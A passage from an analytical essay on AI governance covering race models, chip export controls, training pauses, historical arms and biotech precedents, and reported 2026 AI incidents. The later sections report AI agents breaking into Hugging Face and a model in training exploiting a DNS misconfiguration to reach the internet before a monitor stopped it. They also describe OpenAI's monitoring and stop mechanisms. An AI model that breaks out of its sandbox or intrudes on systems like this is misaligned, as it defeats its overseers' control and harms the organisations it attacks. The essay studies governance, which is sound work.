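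The main predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a further analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice nearly doubled after the opponent had made one. Players who had fallen behind also seemed to take more risks, though this result wasn't significant in every version of the analysis. These patterns deserve only limited weight, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them only after their original hypotheses had failed, and because a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk. If the patterns hold for companies, assuring each developer that its rivals follow the same rule may do more good than raising the penalty for breaking it.

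### Do rules move AI work to less careful developers?

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a rule that binds only one team, but their assumptions are enough to work out its effect. Suppose two teams don't know their capabilities, μ and *e* are both 1, and a law makes one team take full precautions. The other team can now win more easily, so its best choice is to raise its safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82. It wins two times in three, but the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. The improvement depends on the unregulated team caring about disaster, because if it took no precautions, it would always win and always cause one.

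American export controls offer some evidence of how developers respond in practice when a government cuts off something they need. Since 2022, the United States has made it difficult for Chinese firms to buy advanced AI chips. These controls hold back a rival's developers rather than the country's own, and they weren't designed to make AI safer.

At first, Chinese developers found ways around US chip controls. AFP's *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that after Washington stopped Chinese firms from ordering chips through overseas affiliates in 2023, many rented computing power abroad, especially in South-east Asia. By November 2026, overseas data centres supplied roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, according to an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia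 Chips* reports that Chinese firms also built several large computing clusters at home with smuggled hardware. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 while the controls were in force, and AFP wrote in late 2026 that Chinese labs had been slowly catching up with their American rivals.

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced that overseas data centres would need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. Tencent said its next generation of models could take longer to develop. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres, and bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance. As an illustration, if a developer's computing power doubles every year, losing 30% of it sets the developer back about six months. The leading labs may have lost more, because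 they relied on foreign data centres for their most demanding training.

The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers. The economist Haishi Li expects the new rule to slow Chinese AI firms but says that Chinese chipmakers now have the whole Chinese market (Pak, 2026, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*). Hindustan Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Huawei chips. One study found that the controls had helped China repair weak points in its supply chain (Hale, 2026, *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*).

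The controls appear to have slowed Chinese AI first and pushed it toward domestic chips over a longer period. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a CNBC report that the gap between leading Chinese and American models could widen through 2027. Hindustan Times puts China at least ten years behind in making the best chips. The delay matters more if a dangerous system is likely within a few years. If it is further off, the controls may deprive the United States of its main means of influence, because a China that made its own chips would have less to lose by ignoring American rules.

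Displacement makes AI more dangerous only if the work goes to people who take fewer precautions, and none of these reports compares how careful Chinese and American developers are. The controls might also affect the leader's behaviour. In the model with public information, doubling the leader's lead from 0.2 to 0.4 would raise its safety level, but if the same policy also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, its safety level would stay at 0.4. China's Ministry of Commerce called the November rule an abuse of export controls, which suggests that the controls do increase enmity to some extent.

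Hostility also affects whether a lagging country uses a dangerous technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technology races between states, finds that a laggard that is weak, or that faces only a moderately hostile rival, doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. Rewarding restraint is one way to limit hostility. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides gain by keeping to the pact, so nobody has to enforce it.

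### Does a pause store up computing power?

If governments pause large training runs while factories keep making chips, the first developer to start again can make a much larger jump than anyone could have made before the pause. People often call this stock of unused computing capacity a compute overhang.

Suppose the computing power available to a leading developer doubles every year. After a three-year pause, the developer would have eight times as much. Scher and colleagues cite a rate of algorithmic progress of a factor of three each year, which would multiply this by another 27. The first training run after the pause could then use 216 times the effective computing power of the last one before it. Without a pause, developers would have made the same increase in three yearly steps, each a factor of six, and could have studied the systems along the way.

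These numbers, which are again illustrative, depend on a pause changing neither investment nor research. That is unlikely, because companies buy chips for work they expect to do. Alibaba and ByteDance's bankers began to reconsider their plans within days of the November rule, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to South-east Asia. This is weak evidence about a pause, since the rule restricted who could use chips, and other customers may buy those Chinese firms don't get. But if computing power grew by 40% a year, it would be 2.7 times as large after three years, compared with eight times if it doubled every year.

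The size of the jump also depends on how the pause is designed. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows existing AI, so demand for chips would continue and some chips would still accumulate. But its limits on research would slow the improvements in algorithms that account for most of the jump in this example. Governments could lift the limits gradually, for instance by letting training runs grow sixfold a year, the pace they would have kept without a pause. The main danger is that the pause collapses, because whoever leaves first can then use all their accumulated chips at once.

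Even if developers caught up completely after a pause, AGI would arrive no earlier than it would have without one. They would have three more years to study existing systems but would miss the experience of working with intermediate ones. Whether the extra time is worth more than the lost experience depends on whether safety research needs stronger models to make progress, which is a large part of the disagreement between supporters and opponents of a pause.

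### Secrecy and concentrated power

Governments could respond to warnings about AI by treating it as a weapon and putting it under military control, as happened with nuclear physics. American, German and Soviet scientists published important results on fission in open journals until a bomb became a real prospect, and around 1940 the Americans began to conceal theirs. Inside the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a test could ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to wait for more calculations. His colleagues showed that this was improbable but remained worried until the test. The secrecy also hid how far behind Germany was. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

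*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that an AI race would promote secrecy too, making it harder for the public to debate the risks. But nuclear secrecy came from a war against a feared rival, not from an attempt to make physics safer. Secrecy can also keep a race from starting. South Africa began a hidden nuclear programme in 1971, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and dismantled the programme around 1990, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that its rivals didn't respond by building their own weapons. This offers limited reassurance about AI, because a hidden project has no outside inspectors and a misaligned system could threaten people far beyond the country that built it.

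Governance can also concentrate power without involving the army. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. In the first two rows of the table, going from five teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 83% to 67% when capabilities are public. But each merger leaves fewer people in charge of advanced AI, which makes an AI-enabled coup easier. The November 2026 chip rule concentrates power on a smaller scale by letting a single office in the US Commerce Department decide whether a data centre in Malaysia may rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company.

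Not all safety rules concentrate power in this way. In the race model, the chance of disaster depends on the winner's safety level, so a minimum standard that bound every team would reduce the danger without requiring teams to merge. A licensing office is also less of a threat if its criteria are public and courts can overturn its decisions. Both safeguards are harder to keep once officials treat AI as a matter of national security.

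### False assurance

A weak rule can do harm if it makes people less careful. For about three years, American law restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese firms, but those firms could and did legally rent the same kind of hardware abroad. An official who counted only the chips inside China would have missed around 30% of the firms' computing power. A company's safety framework can also mislead people, because the company can rewrite it.

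A certificate that reassures investors without reducing the danger makes this worse, because the investors then fund faster progress towards the system that eventually fails. This builds on Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's point about money.

People usually defend a weak rule as a start. The United States already had an export-control system in 2026, so officials could close the gap quickly when they wanted to. But they acted only after a scandal that drew attention to overseas data centres and led to Nvidia's chief executive briefly losing his job. This suggests that a weak rule is more likely to improve if somebody is responsible for finding and publishing its gaps.

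### Goodwill spent on the wrong rules

In a 2020 post, Aguirre argued for a treaty on autonomous weapons, partly as practice for governing AGI, and several commenters criticised this idea. One expected that such a treaty would improve neither the military use of AI nor the development of AGI, and feared that it would use up the goodwill needed for more important rules. He put at least a 30% chance on the first sufficiently powerful AGI coming from work on science, engineering or commercial services, for which a treaty about warfare would be poorly suited. He also doubted that the popular demand for a human in the loop would change much, since that human could be someone in an office who presses "confirm" each time without really understanding the system's choices.

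He used "goodwill" to mean the relationship between regulators and the people they regulate. He argued that if a costly and pointless rule comes first, AI companies will expect more of the same and treat regulators as opponents, as he thought scientists treat the US Food and Drug Administration. A second critic added that governments can handle only simple rules and that bad rules are hard to repeal. His example was the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which in his view now obstructs private industry in space.

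Aguirre answered that he saw no reason to think goodwill is in fixed supply, and that one international agreement tends to make the next one easier. He also argued that armies will have some policy on autonomous weapons with or without a treaty. Another defender said that critics should compare the Outer Space Treaty with what would have happened if Washington and Moscow had failed to agree in 1967 to keep weapons out of space.

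Neither side had much evidence about goodwill. The worry seems strongest when an early rule restricts companies that later rules would also have to restrict. A weapons treaty mainly restricts armies, so AI developers would have less reason to resent it, though diplomats might still have less time and patience for the next negotiation.

### When each harm is likely

A particular policy may risk some of these harms and not others. The table gives the conditions that make each one likely.

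| Harm | Likely when |
|---|---|
| A later and larger failure | The policy lets AI keep growing more powerful without making the eventual failure much less likely or less damaging, and an early failure would have made people stop. |
| Rivals cut corners | Rivals are hostile, small leads decide who wins, and the policy reveals that the race is close. |
| Work moves to less careful developers | Developers outside the policy are close behind, can get chips and staff, and care less about disaster. |
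| Abrupt progress after a pause | Chip production and algorithm research continue, and the pause could end suddenly. |
| Secrecy and military control | Officials see AI mainly as a weapon, and no outsider may inspect the work. |
| Power in few hands | One office or company decides who can build or use advanced AI, and nobody can overrule it. |
| False assurance | Developers can comply without reducing the danger, and other people drop their own precautions as a result. |
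| Spent goodwill | The policy costs developers a lot, achieves little, is hard to repeal, and falls on people whose cooperation later rules will need. |

The climber argument has little force against the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, because a halt stops AI from becoming more powerful for as long as it lasts. Binding both the United States and China would also remove much of the reason for either to cut corners on safety. The draft's greatest weakness is the risk of abrupt progress if either country withdraws. It would also give the two governments a great deal of authority. A law that only required developers to publish their safety precautions would carry almost none of these dangers, but it could easily give false assurance if nobody checked whether the precautions worked.

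## What do earlier attempts to govern a technology in advance show?

People have tried to govern other technologies early. Physicists and diplomats made plans for atomic energy, biologists wrote rules for gene splicing, and governments negotiated over biological weapons and weapons that choose their own targets. The useful questions about each case are what people had prepared before the capability arrived, how much of it lasted, and what difference it made.

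### Nuclear weapons

H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, three decades before anyone could build one. In it, a nuclear war destroys most of the world's great cities and the survivors set up a world government. The physicist Leo Szilard read the book in 1932. A year later he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release energy on that scale, and he eventually assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In early 1939, after German chemists had split uranium, he asked physicists in several countries to stop publishing on the subject, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway.

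Szilard had more warning than almost anyone, and before the war he used it mainly to keep secrets. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr went further, urging Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was ready so that the three countries could negotiate before a race began. In September the two leaders rejected the idea and agreed that Bohr's activities should be investigated.

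The first detailed American plan for international control of nuclear technology, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, came in March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima. A group of consultants that included Robert Oppenheimer wrote it for the State Department. Nuclear power requires much the same mines and plants as bombs, so inspectors who only watched national plants would always have to guess what the owners intended. The consultants therefore proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and leave safer work to individual countries. Any country that ran a dangerous plant itself would then be breaking the rules, whatever it claimed the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that a state that seized those on its territory would not get far ahead of the others.

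Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. Without its veto, the Soviet Union would have lost its main protection in a Security Council where it was usually outnumbered. The United States would also have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban and destroy the weapons and then agree on controls. In July, during the talks, the Americans tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and a Soviet veto in the Security Council would have blocked the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

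A more generous offer might have failed too. By 1946 the United States had the bomb, and Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build one the previous August. It is also hard to imagine him letting foreigners own Soviet mines. Bohr's approach had the advantage of coming earlier, but Stalin's spies had already told him about the American project, and nobody can know how he would have answered.

Parts of the plan came back later in a weaker form. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, owns no enrichment plants or power reactors, but its inspectors check that countries don't divert material from theirs to make weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires nearly all its members to accept these inspections. This system is close to what the consultants had dismissed as inadequate, and it has worked better than they would have expected. In 1963 President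 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. American and Soviet security guarantees deserve some of the credit, because they gave many allies less reason to build bombs. Kennedy's fear is also a poor measure of what would have happened without the treaty. The early work did nothing to prevent the first arms race, but it helped to slow the spread of the bomb by giving later diplomats a good understanding of which materials matter and where a country could cheat.

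### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He held off after colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

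About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment and not to do the most dangerous ones. For riskier work, researchers would use sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment. Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their federal funding, but companies could choose whether to follow them.

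The rules soon came under commercial pressure as groups raced to clone the insulin gene. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier for the gene that the NIH had not yet certified, and had to destroy their clones and repeat the work. The next year, a Harvard group that wanted to work with the human gene flew to Porton Down, a British military site, to use a laboratory at the highest containment level. A team working with the new company Genentech won the race. It had built the gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines treated more leniently.

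The NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and again over the next few years, until most routine experiments needed only ordinary precautions. It had evidence for doing so. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become able to cause an epidemic. Tests with a mouse virus had found its DNA far less infectious inside bacteria than as part of the virus itself, and nobody had fallen ill. But scientists and companies were also lobbying hard against strict rules, and it's hard to say how far the NIH would have relaxed them on the evidence alone.

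One of Aguirre's critics feared that bad rules on technology are hard to repeal. The NIH guidelines are a good counterexample, probably because the agency could revise them without going through Congress, which considered a law but never passed one. The institutions also outlasted the strict rules. Local biosafety committees still review this kind of research, and the NIH's advisory committee later reviewed the first gene therapy trials.

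Asilomar provides much less evidence about whether early rules prevent disasters, because the danger turned out to be small. It also involved a few hundred researchers, most of whom worked at universities and depended on the same sources of money. Berg argued in 2008 that Asilomar would be harder to repeat because so many scientists had commercial interests by then.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, about six months before Berg's group published the first recombinant DNA molecule. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because of that wording, the treaty covered engineered germs as soon as anyone could make them. It may be the best-drafted example of governing a capability in advance.

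The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union had long resisted inspections on its territory. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought germ weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

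In 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet leaders approved a large secret expansion of their biological weapons programme. Much of it was hidden behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

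The Biological Weapons Convention deliberately covered genetic engineering, but Soviet scientists persuaded their leaders that the technology could produce much better weapons, which gave them a reason to break the treaty. The convention may also have given Western governments false assurance, since they had little way to check whether the Soviet Union was complying.

The Biological Weapons Convention did have some effect. Once evidence of the Soviet weapons program came out, British and American officials could tell Moscow that it was violating its own commitment, and no state today openly defends having biological weapons. But after more than fifty years, the convention still has no inspection system. Members negotiated over one from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose military and commercial secrets.

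### Autonomous weapons as a dry run for AGI

The closest test is the effort to govern autonomous weapons, which are themselves a use of AI. Aguirre's 2020 post for the Future of Life Institute treats that effort as a dry run and a precedent for governing AGI, and lists features the two share. In both cases, rivalry pushes states to race, armies and governments get involved, and much of the work is likely to be secret. People may be unable to predict or control what they have built. As the systems improve, the danger shifts from malfunction to how capable they are.

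He thought diplomats would need practice at this and weren't getting it elsewhere. Bodies that already deal with AI, such as the OECD, tend to leave out military questions because that makes agreement easier, but those questions would matter most in a race for AGI. He also thought autonomous weapons were the easiest issue for military powers to agree on. AI researchers were overwhelmingly against an arms race in them, few companies were making money from them yet, and the public disliked them. In one survey, which the campaign against these weapons had commissioned, 61% of people opposed their use and 22% supported it.

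Aguirre proposed to first ban small, cheap drones that hunt people. He would have left missile defences alone and let governments negotiate over the weapons in between.

Bogosian accepted in the comments that armies could learn a lot from trying to make autonomous systems safe, but thought that a complete ban would prevent this. He thought people needed groundwork for developing AGI responsibly, not for banning it. The Ottawa Treaty against landmines, he noted, technically bans one simple kind of autonomous weapon, and he wasn't sure that anyone had learned much from it that would help with AGI. He also disputed that a ban on autonomous weapons was an easy place to start. Defence companies and national security officials could fight for the weapons, and how easy a ban was would change "in proportion to their battlefield utility".

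Aguirre replied that the Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison than the landmine treaty. He said armies would still have plenty of defensive and non-lethal systems to practise on, and that an agreement about something unimportant to armies would prove very little. He accepted another reader's point that states can fall into an arms race even when they all know they would be better off cooperating, so they need some mechanism that makes cooperation stable.

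The comparison with biological weapons supports Aguirre's argument less than he seems to have thought. The United States gave up those weapons when it saw little use for them, and the Soviet Union, which saw more use for them, violated the ban.

### What happened at the United Nations

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Any one of its 128 member states can block a decision.

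Talks on outlawing killer robots had already failed once, at a major conference in December 2021. According to News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021), opposition from Russia, the United States and others kept the convention's members from ordering treaty negotiations, and they only told their expert group to continue. Campaigners wanted to start a separate process outside the convention, as they had done for landmines and cluster munitions. Diplomats warned that a ban would be of little use if the countries making the weapons didn't join.

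In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), makes clear that this was the deadline for finishing negotiations, although some news reports describe it as the deadline for starting them. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) instead told their experts only to draft elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding, and to report to the review conference of November 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) complained that this tied the talks to a low ambition for three years. Under the mandate, which UNODA (2025) reproduces, the group was to finish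 before the end of 2025 if it could.

The group did agree on a report, in a session on 4 September 2026 that ran into the following morning. Reaching agreement took thirty days of formal meetings over three years. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to a preparatory meeting a few days later. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, governments had accepted a common description of the weapons, agreed that using them lawfully requires human judgment and control, and listed ways to reduce risks and assign responsibility.

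The text was weakened considerably late in the talks. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia, the United States and others. It says the text lost references to the design and development of the weapons, to ethics, and to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington also wanted more flexibility on human judgment. The remaining text, about using weapons lawfully, is much less useful as practice for an AGI treaty, which would have to deal with how developers build a system and whether they can predict what it will do.

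Support for negotiations kept growing, and by September 76 states wanted them, including 70 of the convention's members. In October, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument in a resolution passed by a UN General Assembly committee, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

At the review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The experts may still recommend a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for a legally binding deal that year.

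InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) counts about 100 countries in favour of binding rules and names the United States, Russia and Israel among those against. Russia delayed the talks most. Its procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, and diplomats told The Guardian that it had acted in bad faith while the Americans looked for a compromise. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian's reporting, also lists Germany, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that develop AI weapons and preferred a non-binding agreement. In 2021 Germany's new government had promised to work for a binding ban. But the same article says that European countries supported or were open to a new protocol, so Germany may have changed its position less than it seems.

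Bogosian's prediction has held up better than Aguirre's. Agreement among the main producers did not get easier as armies saw what drones could do in Ukraine and other wars. If this was the easiest case, the prospects for a treaty on AGI are worse than Aguirre hoped. But the convention's rules may account for much of the failure. With 163 states calling for negotiations, a forum that decided by majority would probably have started them. It would then have faced the old problem of a treaty without the countries that make the weapons.

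The talks have produced an agreed description of the weapons and some shared language about human control, which a later treaty could use. So far they have added no binding restrictions to existing humanitarian law. Meanwhile, activists say that drones able to attack on their own have appeared in some conflicts, though not yet on a wide scale. It is often unclear from public information how involved a human was in a particular strike.

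### Dafoe on competition and choice

Dafoe, who moved from academia to Google DeepMind, has a general explanation for results like this. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he responds to the image of technology opening a door, which Jedlička also uses, by saying that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology, but if one adopts it and gains an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

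Dafoe developed this view in a dispute over technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own course and shapes society. Sociologists who closely studied inventions such as the bicycle found people arguing, changing their minds and following dead ends, and concluded that nothing had been inevitable. Dafoe thinks their methods suited small questions but missed large patterns. For example, Germany and Japan returned to their earlier paths of economic growth within about a decade of the devastation of the Second World War. The spread of farming seems to have left the typical person less healthy for thousands of years, which is hard to explain as something people chose. He concludes that a system's response may cancel out an attempt to change it, so reformers should look for places where this will not happen.

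He also thinks a great deal can depend on who is present at a critical moment and what ideas they bring, so he isn't a strict determinist. He gives this belief as a reason for joining DeepMind.

Autonomous weapons fit his account best. The states with the most to gain from them resisted binding rules most firmly, and the pressure grew as the weapons became more useful. The nuclear race of the 1940s fits nearly as well, since Stalin would not accept an American monopoly. But competition alone cannot explain the history of the bomb, because dozens of countries with the wealth and skill to build one have chosen not to. Alliances and inspections made that choice safer.

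Biological weapons are only a partial parallel with AI. The Soviet Union secretly pursued an advantage, but there is little sign that it gained one, and the United States did not resume its offensive programme in response. Recombinant DNA research in 1974 is a much weaker parallel, since researchers stopped work without being legally required to. Competition came later, with the race to produce insulin, and the rules loosened soon afterwards, but evidence was also accumulating at the time that they had been too strict.

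This explanation can be made to fit any outcome, because one can always say that restraint held because the technology offered too little advantage or failed because it offered too much. To test the idea, someone would have to judge the advantage beforehand. Bogosian came close to this in 2020 when he tied the chances of agreement to usefulness in battle, so the outcome in Geneva is a better test than an account of 1946 written with hindsight.

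Even if Dafoe is right, AGI might differ from a better drone. A better drone gives an army an advantage over its rivals, but a country that builds a dangerous AI system may lose control of it. Competition pushes a government to build such a system only if its leaders doubt the danger or fear their rivals more.

### How much four cases can support

Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If nuclear non-proliferation and recombinant DNA count as successes for early governance and the other two as failures, the success rate is 50%, with a standard 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 93%. Even this interval overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the cases as a random sample when they are the ones people remember and write about.

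Other examples would give a different impression. In 1995, members of the same convention that later could not agree on autonomous weapons banned lasers designed to blind people. Armies had not yet come to rely on these lasers, and the ban has largely held. Few people discuss it, perhaps because little happened afterwards. It is also unclear how to count technologies that nobody tried to govern and that did no great harm.

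How an attempt is classified depends on when it is judged. In 1950 the Acheson-Lilienthal report seemed to have failed completely, and its ideas appear more valuable now only because later governments returned to them. Similarly, the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons would look more successful if governments adopted a protocol in 2028.

None of the four technologies could act for itself. Uranium cannot mislead an inspector. People ran the states that broke or blocked these agreements, so other governments could threaten them, bargain with them or wait for them to be replaced. Engineered bacteria come closest, because they can multiply and spread without anyone's help. The scientists at Asilomar dealt with this by using strains that would die outside the laboratory. A bacterium can escape such a weakness only through mutation or by picking up genes from other microbes, whereas a dangerous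 AI system could study the weakness and plan a way around it. These cases therefore offer some evidence about whether governments will refrain from building such a system, but almost none about step 1, which concerns what the system could do once it existed.

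## What did AI governance do when dangerous capabilities appeared?

The events of 2026 partly tested AI governance. One model reached a level of hacking ability that its developer had defined in advance as critical, and AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' computers. Company safety frameworks, evaluation institutes and a few laws already existed. None of the systems came close to a takeover, so these events are evidence about whether people notice danger and act on it, but they leave open whether anyone could contain a much more capable system.

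| Event in 2026 | Who acted | Instrument | Binding? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy rewrite, February | Anthropic | Its safety framework | Company policy | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards |
| Hugging Face attack, July | METR and Redwood Research | Agreement with OpenAI | No | Outsiders described what the agents did over 18 days |
| Same attack, and early results for GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Its own decision | No | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks |
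| Astra reaches "Critical", September | OpenAI | Its safety framework | Company policy | Only selected testers got the full hacking abilities |
| Model in training gets onto the internet, September | OpenAI | Its own decision | No | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra does badly in tests, September | OpenAI | Internal tests | No | OpenAI shelved the October release |
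| US-China summit, September | Both governments | Matching announcements | No | A dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| White House meeting, September | The president and six companies | Accord | No | The companies promised audits and board reviews |
| OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, October | EU AI Office | AI Act | Yes | Both companies answered official questions |
| Same incidents, November | California's governor | Expert recommendations | No | Proposals for new laws in 2027 |
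| OpenAI incidents, November | California's attorney general | Lawsuit | Yes, if he wins | A court will consider OpenAI's responsibility |
| No particular incident, November | Anthropic | Its own decision | No | Anthropic delayed its next large training run |

"Company policy" is a separate category because of California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Fortune (2026) reports that the law, in effect since January, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. A company's voluntary promise can therefore become enforceable. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. But the company still chooses the wording, so its lawyers have a reason to recommend promising less.

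### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI first published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Under it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI has to evaluate models before deployment for several kinds of danger, including hacking and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it meets either of two conditions:

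- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when a person gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI had some warning. After testing a model from November 2025, it expected hacking ability to keep rising and planned as though each new model might reach High, the level below Critical. In February 2026, it deployed the first model it treated as High. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

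By 1 September OpenAI believed Astra met the definition. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found new flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary account. OpenAI decided to give the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers first, and later to more people doing defensive work.

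For everyone else, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI relies on separate filters to stop the rest. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that these filters could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

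OpenAI would probably have restricted Astra even without a framework. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and few companies would want to offer everyone a stronger hacking tool a few weeks later. The framework seems to have mattered more for how quickly and openly OpenAI responded. Staff could compare the results with a written definition, and the company published its suspicion within a day. But under the framework, OpenAI itself judged when its safeguards were good enough. AFP reported that the rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

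In February, Fortune reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a model in the High category for hacking. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released it without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required at that level, and so had broken SB 53. No regulator had resolved the complaint by August. That month, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

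### Two pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks while engineers improved isolation, network controls and monitoring. Some larger runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI restarted the main run on 28 August.

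The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. A model in training exploited a mistake in the settings of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numbers, and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of a policy statement that the company published in November. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. (KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the same pause to agents that had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, and both may have contributed.)

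OpenAI's account of how it found the September problem is encouraging. In July, Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. In September, a second model that monitors training flagged the problem, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If this is right, the monitoring OpenAI strengthened after the July incident detected the September one.

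In November OpenAI described another safeguard, called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher's job requests an identification number from Control Room. If a model acts as an agent in the job, OpenAI must also have approved a safety case for it, which is a documented argument that the work is safe enough.
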